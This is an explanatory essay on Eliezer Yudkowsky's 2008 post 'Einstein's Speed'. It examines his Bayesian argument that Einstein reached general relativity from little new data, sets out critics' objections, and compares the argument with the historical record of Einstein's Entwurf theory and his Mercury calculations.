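# "Einstein's Speed": Yudkowsky's argument that Einstein found general relativity by using little evidence well

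## What Yudkowsky says Einstein did

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published the blog post *Einstein's Speed* on 21 May 2008. In it he argues that Albert Einstein reached general relativity, his 1915 theory of gravity, with almost no new experimental data, by inferring more than other physicists did from what they all already knew. The post is mainly about how sure a person can reasonably be of a theory before experiments have settled the matter.

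*Einstein's Speed* belongs to a series on quantum mechanics that Yudkowsky began on 9 April 2008 and later indexed in *The Quantum Physics Sequence*. Much of the series defends the many-worlds interpretation. When the equations of quantum theory are applied to a measurement, they yield a combination of several outcomes, yet an observer only ever sees one. The traditional account adds a rule, called collapse, that makes all the outcomes but one disappear. The many-worlds interpretation omits that rule, so every outcome occurs, each in its own branch of the world. In *The Dilemma*, posted on 13 May, Yudkowsky uses this dispute to separate two standards of judgement. Under the customary rules of science, a new theory must make a new prediction that experiment can confirm, and many-worlds, as he presents it, makes none that the older account doesn't. Probability theory favours the simpler of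 two theories that fit the same data, and he holds that many-worlds is simpler in a strict sense, because it would take fewer lines to write as a computer program. He concludes that many-worlds "wins outright", though physicists remain divided about it.

That division makes many-worlds an awkward example for anyone not already persuaded. General relativity serves Yudkowsky better because it has passed its tests, so the only remaining dispute is over how Einstein found it. Yudkowsky laid the groundwork a day earlier in *Faster Than Science*, where he points out that somebody has to choose which ideas to test and that the rules of science leave open how. A scientist could take hypotheses from a robot-controlled Ouija board fed with the digits of pi, and experiments would judge them like any others. In practice the board would never produce a good theory, because wrong theories vastly outnumber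 right ones. So a scientist who proposes a right one must have worked something out beforehand, and for a while rationally knows something that science has not yet confirmed. *Einstein's Speed* opens with a mild example, a researcher who finds a strong mathematical regularity in a mass of old measurements but has not yet used it to make a new prediction. Most people would accept that researcher's confidence, but Yudkowsky expects Einstein's case to disturb them.

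### The physics

Special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, starts from the principle that the laws of physics are the same for everyone who moves at a constant speed in a straight line. A passenger in a smoothly moving, windowless train cannot tell from any experiment on board how fast the train is going. Einstein added that light has the same speed for all such observers. So observers in relative motion disagree about lengths, durations and which distant events happen at the same time. Physicists therefore treat space and time as a single four-dimensional spacetime.

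Newton's theory of gravity conflicted with special relativity because in it the Sun pulls on the Earth instantly, across any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. General relativity replaces this pull with the geometry of spacetime. Matter curves spacetime, and bodies in free fall follow the straightest available paths through it. The field equations describe how matter determines the curvature.

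Einstein started from the equivalence principle, his 1907 assumption that uniform acceleration and a uniform gravitational field are physically indistinguishable. Someone in a closed box pulled through empty space by a rocket at steadily increasing speed would feel heavy and, without air resistance, would see a hammer and a feather dropped together reach the floor at the same time. The same would happen in a box at rest on a planet's surface.

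Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so the planet's closest point to the Sun, the perihelion, moves forward. In Newtonian theory, the pull of the other planets explains most of this motion. The remainder, called the Mercury anomaly, is 43 arcseconds per century, so the orbit would take more than 8,000 years to turn by one extra degree. Astronomers had known of a discrepancy since 1859 but had no agreed explanation.

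### Bayes' rule and bits of evidence

Yudkowsky's standard of rational belief is Bayesian: beliefs come in degrees, and evidence changes them by a fixed rule. The rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A hypothesis's prior is the probability a reasoner gives it before counting that evidence. The hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses the reasoner must choose from.

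In *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* Yudkowsky works through a lottery in which six numbers out of seventy win, so there are 131,115,985 possible tickets. He imagines a box that always beeps for the winning combination and beeps for a losing one a quarter of the time. A beep has a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, so it multiplies the odds on that ticket by four. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so a beep is worth two bits. Beeps from fourteen independent boxes provide 28 bits and raise a ticket's odds from about 1 to 131 million to roughly 2 to 1. Singling out one hypothesis takes more bits when the hypothesis space is larger.

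Bits measure the strength of evidence, and a small amount of data can be strong evidence. Mark Xu, in a short post on the subject, gives the example of a stranger who introduces himself as Mark Xu. The odds that a random person has that name are, generously, one to a million. After the introduction, most people would accept a bet at 20 to 1 that the name matches his driving licence, so hearing two words has given them about 24 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky's argument depends on this distinction between the amount of data and the strength of evidence, since he writes that Einstein had little data, and Einstein's evidence could still have been strong.

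### Einstein's steps

Yudkowsky tells the history loosely and admits to skipping much of it. His account starts with the fact that nobody in a closed room can tell how fast the room is moving. Einstein thought that a quantity nobody could observe did not belong in the laws of physics. Yet Maxwell's equations, the nineteenth-century laws of electricity and magnetism, seem to contain an absolute speed, the speed of light. Einstein rebuilt physics so that only relative speeds remained.

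Einstein then tried to do the same for acceleration. In Yudkowsky's version, he felt that there should be no difference between a room accelerating northward in a still universe and a universe accelerating southward around a still room. The person inside is pressed against the wall either way, so in the second description the moving universe must press them there, and moving matter must therefore produce gravitational waves. This is a bolder idea than the equivalence principle, under which an instrument in a closed room can't distinguish acceleration from gravity. Even a simple instrument does register the acceleration, as one commenter under *Einstein's Speed* objected.

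The next clue was the long-known fact that inertial mass, a body's resistance to being pushed, always equals gravitational mass, the strength with which gravity acts on it. This is why heavy and light things fall alike. By contrast, an electron and a muon, its heavier relative, have the same charge but different masses, so the same electric force accelerates them differently. Newton's theory allows the inertial and gravitational masses to be equal but doesn't explain why they are. Einstein supposed that gravity was itself a kind of inertia. If the Earth circles the Sun because it is carrying on as straight as it can, its path doesn't depend on its mass, and the equality is no longer a coincidence. But an orbit can only count as straight if spacetime near the Sun is curved.

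Einstein then spent several years learning the mathematics of curved spaces. The new theory also had to respect special relativity and conserve energy and momentum. Yudkowsky writes that Einstein chose the simplest remaining theory with the properties he thought it should have, including some that nobody had observed but that fit the general style of physical law. He then calculated Mercury's orbit from the theory and got the previously unexplained precession. As far as Yudkowsky knew, Einstein had not used that number until then. Yudkowsky adds that Einstein completed the whole chain of reasoning without making a mistake that only further experiments could have corrected, but the historical record casts some doubt on this claim.

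### The alternate Earth

To show how impressive he finds this, Yudkowsky imagines a different history of physics after 1800. In it, physicists accept Hendrik Lorentz's proposal that moving objects physically shrink as they pass through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Astronomers add a correction for Mercury to Newton's law and attribute it to some distortion of the ether. Decades later, precise atomic clocks in aeroplanes run slightly fast compared with clocks on the ground, and physicists add another correction. More observations lead to more corrections, until somebody notices that a single set of simple equations, the ones Einstein wrote down in 1915, covers all of them.

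The physicists of that Earth would say that nobody could have found the theory sooner. They would argue that many makeshift theories fit Mercury's orbit, so even a perfect Bayesian superintelligence would first have needed measurements of slowed clocks and bent starlight. They would be right that Mercury's orbit alone was not enough. But Yudkowsky thinks they wrongly assume that measurements of gravity are the only evidence about gravity, and he uses Einstein's career as a counterexample.

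Yudkowsky also uses the story as an analogy for quantum theory. He thinks our own physicists have kept an unexplained extra rule there because it came first, much as the imaginary physicists did with gravity. The story illustrates how the number of experiments a community needs to find a theory depends on how the community reasons as well as on the theory. Because the history is invented, it cannot show how likely such a detour was. Yudkowsky guesses only that it would have happened on some small fraction of possible Earths, "perhaps even a sizeable fraction".

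### A prior over the character of physical law

Yudkowsky proposes that Einstein's hypotheses were about what physical laws in general are like, and that each law already known counted as an observation bearing on them. The more obvious setup takes every possible equation for gravity as the hypothesis space and the motions of falling bodies and planets as the data. Einstein's success would then seem inexplicable, because those data could never have picked out his equations from so many.

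Yudkowsky gives no formula, but the structure is one that statisticians know as a hierarchical model. Write C for a possible character of physical law, for example "no law mentions a quantity that nobody could observe", and G for a candidate law of gravity. Then

P(G, given the known laws) = the sum, over every C, of P(G, given C) × P(C, given the known laws)

The reasoner starts with what Yudkowsky calls an Occam prior, which gives more weight to the simpler of the possible characters. The reasoner then updates this prior by Bayes' rule on mechanics, electromagnetism and special relativity. In Yudkowsky's phrase, this is how Einstein "learned the alphabet in which physics was written". To take made-up numbers, suppose that one character makes each of three known laws four times as probable as a rival character does. Together the three laws multiply its odds against the rival by 64, or six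 bits, without any measurement of gravity. A character that has gained weight makes some laws of gravity much more probable than others, so most of the equations in the original space become negligible.

Yudkowsky can therefore say that Einstein was data-driven after all, even though Einstein spent his days in a chair, studying mathematics and thinking about how he would have designed the universe, as Aristotle did with much less success. In terms of probability, Einstein was doing induction on a very large body of data, which included all the experiments behind the laws he took as his models. Yudkowsky grants that Einstein also knew from observation that things fall, but claims that he did not work backwards from the exact motion of Mercury, and that he needed far less new data than the physicists of the alternate Earth because he got more out of the old data.

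The argument depends on the laws of physics sharing a character, which they might not have done. If each law had its own style, knowing some of them would not help in finding the next. Yudkowsky takes Einstein's success as a sign that the laws do share a character, and that it is strong enough to predict the form of an unknown law. He says that nobody knows why they share it.

### His cautions

Yudkowsky does not recommend the method for general use. "In everyday life, you want every scrap of evidence you can get", he writes, and he would have people rely on pure thought only where experiments are too costly or too dangerous. He also warns that the historical record is biased. People remember the scientist who solved a problem first, who will often be someone who reasoned from the least evidence and happened to reason well, and they mostly forget those who tried the same and failed. He doubts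 that luck explains Einstein, who succeeded several times when there were too many possible theories to find the right one by guessing, but he tells readers to keep the bias in mind when they draw lessons about prudent reasoning.

Yudkowsky also does not think that Einstein had a gift beyond everyone else's reach. He supposes that one person in a million has the raw intelligence of a potential world-class genius, a figure he calls random, which would mean that at least six thousand such people were alive in 2008. Three days earlier, in *Changing the Definition of Science*, he had written that human minds are so noisy that once they go wrong, it takes orders of magnitude more evidence to correct them. He thinks people lack practice in reasoning from little evidence, and he complains that science does not even try to train its members to do it. He suggests practising on questions whose answers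 will come out later, perhaps by betting in small prediction markets, though he marks this as speculation.

Near the end, Yudkowsky writes, "Don't think this is easy". He is comparing two kinds of professional effort and leaves out amateurs with opinions. He reminds readers of the famous cases in which armchair reasoning failed.

These warnings are in tension with Yudkowsky's defence of Einstein's confidence. When a journalist asked what he would do if the 1919 eclipse observations contradicted his theory, Einstein answered that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky thinks this answer was reasonable. He argues that anyone able to pick out the right theory at all must already have had nearly enough evidence to be sure of it. He anticipates the question of how Einstein could know that he had reasoned correctly, but replies only that one should not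 criticise people when they turn out to be right.

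## Does finding the right theory show that the evidence was already strong?

In *Einstein's Arrogance*, posted on 25 September 2007, Yudkowsky claims that whoever finds the right theory must already have strong evidence for it. If he is right, Einstein could have been justified in his confidence in general relativity before astronomers tested it by photographing an eclipse.

### The counting argument

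Yudkowsky imagines 100 million candidate theories, exactly one of which is true. Suppose they all start out equally probable. Evidence then works like a test that the true theory always passes and false theories sometimes pass by accident. Each extra bit of evidence halves the number of false theories that pass.

| Bits of evidence | False theories expected to pass | Probability that a theory which passes is true |
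|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95 | 1% |
| 27 | 0.75 | 57% |
| 34 | 0.006 | over 99% |

A theorist with 20 bits of evidence is left with almost a hundred theories and no reason to prefer the true one. It takes about 27 bits to make the true theory more probable than all its rivals together. Yudkowsky's general rule is that the bits of evidence needed to locate a theory roughly equal the theory's complexity in bits. He applies the rule to hunches too, because a hunch is a process in a brain, and a brain without that evidence has nothing to guide it to the right answer.

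Going from 50% to 99% confidence in a theory takes fewer than seven further bits of evidence, however many candidates there were at the start. Yudkowsky thinks it would be a strange coincidence for a successful theorist's evidence to stop within such a narrow range. In his example, general relativity is a 29.3-bit hypothesis, and 29.5 bits from Einstein's reading in physics would have left him with a confidence only slightly above 50%. Yudkowsky adds that human brains waste much of the evidence they receive, so Einstein probably had far more than a perfect reasoner would have needed.

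In a discussion of the post, MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Einstein's Arrogance* objected that someone whose evidence supports a probability of 55% should expect to be right only 55% of the time. This is correct, but MinibearRex withdrew the objection after another reader, JoshuaZ, explained that Yudkowsky was making a different claim. Yudkowsky argues that few bodies of evidence are strong enough to single out a theory but too weak to make it nearly certain.

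That claim is most plausible when evidence comes in large pieces, like the 24 bits in a stranger's name. But evidence can also build up slowly, and then a theorist who keeps comparing the candidates may notice the right one when it is only slightly ahead of its rivals.

### A lucky draw

The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment on the original post that most theorists believe they have the right theory and are wrong. Einstein may have reasoned as they did and been right by luck, in which case his success doesn't show that he had good reason for his confidence.

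The table shows how this could happen. Suppose that 1,000 theorists each have 20 bits of evidence and each pick one of the 96 or so surviving theories at random. About ten of them will be right, although their evidence justified only about 1% confidence in any one theory. With 17 bits, about one of the thousand would still be right on average. A theorist can therefore succeed by luck without enough evidence, though each missing bit roughly halves the chance of success. Yudkowsky overlooks this when he writes that no mental process can find one target in a million with only 19 bits. With 19 bits, about two false targets would remain alongside the true one, so a random choice would succeed about one time in three.

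Another commenter tried to settle the matter with Bayes' rule. The commenter assumed that only one in a thousand scientists who propose a theory has sufficient evidence for it, that such a scientist is right 95% of the time, and that the others guess blindly among 100 million theories. On these assumptions, a scientist who turns out to be right almost certainly had sufficient evidence. But the result depends on the others having no evidence. If they have 20 bits of evidence and a 1% chance of success, the probability that a successful scientist had sufficient evidence falls to about 9%. Hanson's objection requires only that such partly informed theorists exist.

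Yudkowsky answered Hanson that he had picked Einstein because Einstein had already been "lucky" once, with special relativity. He added that Einstein would have needed a lot of evidence to have even a remote chance of being right. The repeated success he cites in *Einstein's Speed* is evidence against luck. If each of the 1,000 theorists made two independent attempts with a 1% chance each, the chance that any of them succeeded twice would be only about one in ten. But Einstein's successes were not independent, because general relativity builds on special relativity. His failures also count, and he was just as confident in the Entwurf theory of 1913, which had the wrong field equations.

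The commenter Tarleton asked whether people often propose complex theories that turn out to be wrong. Yudkowsky replied that they don't propose quintillions of wrong theories for every right one. Even if the ratio were ten to one, he wrote, the people who guess well must have massive evidence. He thought it more likely that those who guess wrong had reasoned badly than that they had almost enough evidence and picked the wrong theory from those it hadn't ruled out.

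The first part of this reply is sound. Among 100 million equally probable theories, a success rate of one in eleven would require about 23 bits of evidence. But a theorist who knew only that one in eleven such theories is right should be about 9% confident, so massive evidence can still fall well short of near certainty. Yudkowsky could answer that Einstein was one of the good reasoners and had much more than 23 bits, but Einstein would then have needed some way to tell that he was one of them. One commenter imagined a theorist who believes he has 30 bits but has an even chance of being badly biased and having only 20. With 100 million candidates, the probability that his theory is right would be a little under one half. The commenter concluded that an experiment such as the eclipse observation tests the theorist's judgement as much as the theory.

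### Other discoveries

Einstein is a single case, and JoshuaZ compared the argument with four other cases in the 2011 discussion. Two fit it well. Johannes Kepler had Tycho Brahe's accurate records of the planets, and once he tried ellipses, he could see that they matched the records. He also found a simple relation between the sizes of the orbits and the planets' periods, which no earlier model had contained. Isaac Newton then derived Kepler's results and a rough account of the tides from his law of gravity. In both cases, once someone had the right hypothesis, they could immediately see that a large amount of evidence supported it.

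The theory of burning developed differently, because people had the right idea long before they had strong evidence for it. Early chemists could suppose that a burning object gives off a substance, later called phlogiston, or that it takes something from the air. Both ideas explained why a candle goes out in a closed vessel. JoshuaZ thought that a good Bayesian in 1680 might even have preferred the first idea, which was wrong. Chemists settled the question only when careful weighing showed that some metals gain weight when they burn.

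JoshuaZ's last case was dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. Physicists had many candidates for what it might be, and in 2011 he expected them to find the answer by slow elimination. He concluded that Yudkowsky's picture fits much of the history of physics and astronomy but is less reliable in other fields.

A reader called lessdazed replied that Yudkowsky was describing the least evidence an intelligent reasoner needs, and was making no claim about how science usually proceeds. If physicists have narrowed the candidates to a handful, better use of the data they already have might identify the right one. JoshuaZ answered that some facts cannot be discovered without new data. He doubted that any mind could infer quarks from what people observe with unaided senses.

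Four hand-picked cases can't show how often discoveries follow either pattern, but the chemistry case is enough to show that people can find the right theory without enough evidence to be sure of it. The chemists had only two broad ideas to compare, and when there are so few options, people can hit on the right one with very little evidence.

### How many theories were there?

Yudkowsky's 100 million is only an example, and a commenter named Tom McCabe doubted that Einstein had faced a large search space at all. In suitable units, the field equations fit on one line:

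G = 8πT

Here G describes the curvature of spacetime, and T describes the matter, energy and momentum in it. Both are tensors, arrays of quantities that change in a fixed way when one changes the coordinates. McCabe argued that general requirements leave almost no room to alter the equation. Four assumptions make the point more exact:

- The equations keep the same form in all coordinates.
- Energy and momentum are conserved locally.
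- Curvature enters the equations only in its simplest form, without higher powers or derivatives.
- The equations reduce to Newton's theory when gravity is weak and motion is slow.

Together these leave only Einstein's equations, with one adjustable number, the cosmological constant. According to McCabe, Einstein needed years because even one theory of this kind is hard to work out, not because he had ten million versions to sort through.

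Yudkowsky replied that this supported him, because he had claimed only that Einstein must have had enough evidence to single out the theory, and McCabe was describing how the evidence did so. He also accused McCabe of hindsight, since someone who started from other facts known at the time might have made a different theory look inevitable. Another commenter thought that most of the bits were needed to reach the decision to describe gravity with tensors, which was far from obvious. The third assumption isn't required by the framework, and physicists have since studied many alternatives that drop it, including f(R) gravity, which uses a more complicated function of curvature.

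McCabe and Yudkowsky were partly counting from different starting points. McCabe started after the general requirements were in place, while Yudkowsky included the evidence for them. The starting point matters for Hanson's objection. Luck is easy to believe if common knowledge had already reduced the field to a hundred theories, because Einstein then needed fewer than seven more bits. It is a much poorer explanation if he had to find the requirements himself among many plausible ones. Nobody has counted the candidates a physicist could have taken seriously in 1912, so we can't calculate which case is right.

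### The problem of old evidence

On Yudkowsky's account, Einstein's evidence consisted mostly of facts that physicists already knew. The philosopher Clark Glymour, in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980), raised a difficulty for Bayesians about such facts, now called the problem of old evidence. In terms of probabilities, Bayes' rule is

P(theory, given fact) = P(theory) × P(fact, given theory) / P(fact)

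If everyone is already certain of the fact, then P(fact) and P(fact, given theory) are both 1, because the fact is certain whether or not one assumes the theory. The two cancel, so the theory is as probable as before. Glymour's example was the Mercury anomaly. Astronomers had known of it for decades by 1915, so by this reasoning it could not support general relativity, yet physicists regarded it as strong support. Bayesian Spectacles' *The Problem of Old Evidence* quotes the philosophers Jan Sprenger and Stephan Hartmann, who call the problem "one of the most troubling and persistent challenges" to the Bayesian account of how evidence supports theories.

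One reply is to use the probabilities a person would have assigned without knowing about the anomaly. The likelihood ratio then compares how strongly each theory predicts the anomaly, regardless of when anyone learned of it. Jefferys goes further in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data* and says that Glymour made an elementary error. Yudkowsky needs some reply of this kind because, in counting bits, he treats everything Einstein knew as evidence still to be counted. It remains difficult to say what Einstein would have believed if he had never heard of the anomaly, and whether anyone would then have thought of the theory.

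The philosopher Daniel Garber gave a different answer in 1983, developing a suggestion of Glymour's own. He argued that the theory's probability rose because of the discovery that general relativity implies the anomaly, which was new even though the anomaly was already known. Unlike an ideal Bayesian, who sees every logical consequence of a theory immediately, a physicist has to calculate them. Garber's answer describes Einstein's position in 1915 more naturally. It also means that some of Einstein's confidence came from mathematics he had worked out, which a count of the bits in his observations would leave out.

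### Later criticism

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), argues that this omission is serious. He accepts that bits are a useful measure when the possible answers are already available, such as whether a stranger is called Mark, but he thinks it is nonsense to describe the discovery of scientific theories this way. If every PhD in fundamental physics had contributed one usable bit about how to unite quantum theory with general relativity, he writes, physicists would have solved the problem many times over. In his view, most scientific work goes into constructing models, and Bayesianism provides almost no guidance on how to do that.

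Ngo's example is weaker than it looks, because a thousand theses that repeat the same bit of evidence still provide only one bit. His broader point is better. The counting argument starts with a list of theories and uses evidence to eliminate the false ones, but Einstein had no list and had to build the theory he then judged. Yudkowsky can answer that he is setting a limit on any method, not describing one. However a mind builds its theories, it can't reliably reach true ones unless its choices somehow depend on what is true. But that limit applies to reliable success, and a single success may not have come from a reliable method.

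Ngo also rejects the assumption that exactly one candidate is true and all the others are equally false. General relativity conflicts with quantum theory, so it is probably not exactly true, although it is much closer to the truth than Newton's theory. A Bayesian could ask which theory predicts best within a certain range, and one commenter under the essay argued that Bayesian methods can handle such questions. The counting argument would still apply, but several theories might count as right answers, and finding one of them would take fewer bits.

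*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, an essay posted in August 2025, challenges the mathematics behind Yudkowsky's standard, mainly on the grounds that no theorem in favour of Bayesian reasoning covers a problem as complex as Einstein's. Some theorems show that a reasoner who breaks the rules of probability will accept bets that lose money whatever happens, but avoiding such bets doesn't make a person's beliefs accurate. Others show that, under certain conditions, for any decision method there is a Bayesian one that does at least as well. But these theorems don't require the prior to summarise what the reasoner knows, and their conditions often fail when the hypothesis space has infinitely many dimensions, as a space of all possible physical laws would.

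The essay's standard is instead calibration, meaning that claims made with 95% confidence should be true about 95% of the time. A Bayesian with a bad prior can follow every rule and still be badly calibrated for a long time. In a comment, a Bayesian statistician said the mathematical points were correct but thought they missed the larger picture, in which Bayes' rule is a good simplified model of reasoning. That defence is reasonable for everyday statistics, but the critic vae points out in *vae's Shortform* that Yudkowsky needs more from the rule, because his ideal must set a limit on how Einstein could have found relativity and so must also cover old evidence and uncertainty about mathematics.

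The counting argument doesn't need most of these theorems, only the fact that weak evidence leaves many candidate theories possible. The inference from Einstein's success to his right to be certain is more open to objection, because calibration concerns how often a person's confident claims turn out true, and one correct theory is little evidence of that.

Ngo had pressed Yudkowsky on a similar point in a 2021 exchange about how quickly AI systems would gain capabilities. Yudkowsky drew confident conclusions about AI from general theories of rational choice, and Ngo asked what those theories had successfully predicted in advance. In the discussion afterward, readers cited *Einstein's Arrogance* as an early statement of the view that a deep theory can deserve confidence before it has been tested. Ngo was asking what other people should believe when they lack the time to examine the reasoning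 themselves, and he did not object to Yudkowsky trusting his own intuitions.

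## What the historical record shows about Einstein's use of data

Yudkowsky writes in *Einstein's Speed* that Einstein used the Mercury anomaly only to verify a theory he had reached by other means, and that he made no mistakes along the way that would have needed further experiments to correct. Einstein's letters and working notes show that he had Mercury in mind from the beginning and tested an earlier, wrong theory against it in 1913. He also made many mistakes, although he found most of them by calculating.

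### Falling bodies and bent light, 1907–1912

Einstein began working on gravity in 1907, while writing a review of special relativity. The philosopher of science Norton (2020) recounts in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* that he first tried to adapt Newton's law directly to special relativity. In the resulting theory, a body's downward acceleration depended on its sideways speed and its internal energy. This conflicted with the old observation that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, so he dropped the attempt. The equivalence principle gave him another approach. The accelerating box was one example of a gravitational field in which all bodies fall with the same acceleration, and he could try to generalise from it.

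According to MathPages' *Conquering the Perihelion*, Einstein told his friend Conrad Habicht as early as 1907 that he hoped his new theory of gravity would account for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. He wrote to Habicht on 24 December of that year.

In 1911 Einstein calculated that starlight passing the edge of the Sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds. Astronomers could test this by photographing stars near the Sun during a total eclipse. *Einstein's Attitude Towards Experiments* notes that his final theory gives twice that value because it includes the curvature of space as well as the effect of gravity on time. Rain ruined an attempt to measure the bending in Brazil in 1912. In July 1914 the astronomer Erwin Freundlich set out for the Crimea to try again during an August eclipse, but the First World War broke out before then and the Russian authorities detained him. A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN]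 Einstein's Speed*, a 2012 discussion of Yudkowsky's post, pointed out that a successful measurement in these years would have contradicted Einstein's prediction at the time. Such a result might have made him look for his error sooner, or it might have persuaded other physicists to ignore him.

Meanwhile, Einstein's own principles had come into conflict. In his 1912 theory of unchanging gravitational fields, the speed of light, c, varies from place to place and does the work of Newton's gravitational potential. Inside a uniformly accelerating box it increases steadily with height x:

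c = c₀ + ax

Einstein's first equation for gravity allowed this solution, but he then found that the equation violated the conservation of momentum. He corrected it, and for a field in empty space that varies in only one direction the new equation gave

√c = √c₀ + bx

where a and b are constants. The two formulas agree approximately over very small distances and nowhere else, so the corrected theory no longer treated the whole accelerating box as a gravitational field. Einstein kept the conservation law and reluctantly accepted that the equivalence principle held only for "infinitely small fields".

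### The Zurich notebook and the Entwurf theory

In August 1912 Einstein moved to Zurich, where he worked with his former classmate, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. A notebook of his calculations from that period survives, and Norton has published a guide to it. Early in the notebook, Einstein wrote down the metric, a set of ten quantities at each point of spacetime that fix distances and durations there. He then needed field equations to determine the metric from the matter present. Grossmann apparently told him about the Riemann tensor, which measures curvature, and Einstein used it to form the Ricci tensor, the main ingredient of the final equations.

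Einstein struggled to recover Newton's theory for weak gravity. Three terms in the Ricci tensor had to vanish, and he found coordinates that removed them. But he also assumed that in a weak, static field only one of the metric's ten components varies from place to place. This assumption is false in general relativity and is enough to block the modern derivation of Newton's theory, though Norton leaves open whether this was why Einstein gave up the approach. Einstein next tried using only part of the Ricci tensor, which gave him almost the right equations. He soon abandoned them in the notebook but later published them, in November 1915.

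Historians disagree about why Einstein rejected the equations. Physicists today restrict their coordinates for convenience. In *Arch and scaffold* (2015), the historians of science Janssen and Renn argue that Einstein instead treated the restriction as a permanent part of the theory. The restricted equations then failed in rotating coordinates, where he needed them to hold to interpret centrifugal force as gravity. Norton holds the minority view that Einstein understood the restriction as a free choice but rejected the equations because he wrongly treated coordinate systems as physically real. On both accounts, Einstein's mistake was conceptual, and no observation had counted against the equations.

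Einstein and Grossmann published the Entwurf theory in June 1913. Einstein had derived its field equations from the conservation of energy and momentum, and they held only in certain coordinates. In August he justified this limitation with the "hole argument", which he took to prove that equations valid in all coordinates could not determine the gravitational field in a region without matter.

### The 1913 Mercury calculation

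That June, Einstein's friend Michele Besso, an engineer, came to Zurich, and the two calculated what the Entwurf theory implied for Mercury's orbit. Einstein worked out the Sun's gravitational field by successive approximations. Besso derived an equation for a planet's motion in that field, and Einstein used it to find the angle between the points where the planet is closest to the Sun and farthest from it. If the Sun's pull followed Newton's law and nothing else acted on the planet, this angle would be exactly half a turn. Any excess is the perihelion's advance during half an orbit.

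Einstein and Besso obtained 1,821 arcseconds per century, more than three times the effect of all the other planets, and Einstein wrote "independently checked" beside it. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) traces the error to the volume of the Earth, which they had used to calculate the mass of the Sun. Their figure for the volume was ten times too large, which made the mass ten times too large. The formula contains the square of the mass, so the answer was a hundred times too large. Without this error, the theory predicts 18 arcseconds, five-twelfths of the value in general relativity.

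Einstein later put the unexplained motion at 45 arcseconds, give or take 5. The Entwurf theory therefore fell short by 27, more than five times the stated uncertainty. He and Besso considered whether the Sun's rotation could explain the rest, but its effect was much too small and in the wrong direction. Einstein kept quiet about the result and went on developing the theory.

Janssen and Renn call this "perfectly rational". They argue that a genuine prediction of 1,800 arcseconds would have refuted the theory, while a shortfall was disappointing but not especially troublesome. Their judgement is reasonable, because unseen matter near the Sun could have caused the remainder, and Newton's theory explained none of the anomaly. But Einstein had used Mercury to test a theory two years before he finished general relativity.

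### Certainty about the wrong theory

In March 1914 Einstein wrote to Besso, "I do not doubt any more the correctness of the whole system", whether or not the coming eclipse observation succeeded. The system he meant was the Entwurf theory, though AIP's *Einstein's portrait* quotes the letter alongside his delight at the confirmation of 1919. In another letter that month, published by the Einstein Papers Project, he wrote that he no longer had "the slightest doubt" about the theory, because he believed he had proved that its equations held for reference systems moving in any way. The proof was mistaken, since the equations do not hold even in a uniformly rotating system.

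Einstein's remark about the eclipse is ambiguous. He may have meant only that cloudy weather wouldn't trouble him, not that he would have ignored a contrary measurement. Either way, he was certain of a theory that had the wrong field equations and predicted half the correct amount of light bending.

This weakens Yudkowsky's defence of Einstein's confidence. Yudkowsky tells critics to "Wait for an occasion where they are wrong", and March 1914 is such an occasion. Einstein felt certain about wrong theories as well as right ones. In Bayesian terms, a scientist's certainty is evidence for a theory only if the scientist is more likely to feel certain about right theories than about wrong ones.

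Einstein may still have had good grounds for certainty after 1915. Unlike the Entwurf theory, his theory by then explained Mercury's motion and had equations that held in all coordinates. The Entwurf theory was also mostly right, since it already described gravity by the metric and had freely falling bodies follow the straightest available paths. But Einstein's judgement of when he had enough evidence was less reliable than his success with general relativity suggests.

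### The autumn of 1915

In September 1915 Einstein checked the Entwurf equations for rotating coordinates again and found that they failed. In October he discovered a flaw in his argument that no other field equations were possible. Neither discovery required a new measurement. He then submitted four papers to the Prussian Academy of Sciences on successive Thursdays:

- On 4 November he returned to the equations he had abandoned in the Zurich notebook, which hold in a wide range of coordinates.
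- On 11 November he extended them to all coordinates by assuming that all matter is electromagnetic in nature.
- On 18 November he derived the missing 43 arcseconds of Mercury's motion.
- On 25 November he added a term that made the assumption about matter unnecessary, and so reached the final field equations.

Einstein therefore explained Mercury's orbit a week before he had the finished theory. The result still held in the finished theory because the term he added is zero in the empty space around the Sun. The Mercury calculation also showed that several components of the metric vary near the Sun, even where gravity is weak. According to Janssen and Renn, this freed him from his earlier, mistaken assumption that only one of them does. He worked so quickly partly because he reused the methods he and Besso had developed in 1913.

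On 28 November Einstein explained to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld why he had given up the Entwurf theory. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Letter from Albert Einstein to Arnold Sommerfeld* (2010) summarises his three reasons: he could not interpret the forces in a rotating system as gravity, the theory gave the wrong value for Mercury, and his attempt to derive it from mathematical principles had failed. Einstein did count Mercury against the old theory, but he wrote this after finding the right value. He had known about the 18 arcseconds for two years without giving up the theory, so the mismatch alone probably would not have made him start again.

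In a 2008 comment under *Einstein's Speed*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that Einstein had taken a long detour between 1913 and 1915, and that one of the main reasons he abandoned it was apparently a prediction for Mercury that was too small by a factor of two. Aaronson asked whether "not even Einstein was a Bayesian superintelligence". Someone, evidently Yudkowsky, to whom the comment was addressed, replied "Correction accepted" and agreed that Einstein hadn't been close to one. A later edited text of *Einstein's Speed* still contains both disputed claims, unchanged.

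Aaronson's correction refutes the claim that Einstein used Mercury only for verification. Yudkowsky's claim about mistakes may still hold if read literally, because he wrote of mistakes that would have required *further* experimental evidence. The Mercury anomaly was old evidence, and Einstein found his other errors on paper. But Yudkowsky describes a single long chain of successful reasoning, whereas Einstein had nearly correct equations in his notebook, rejected them and spent more than two years on the wrong ones.

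### What guided Einstein

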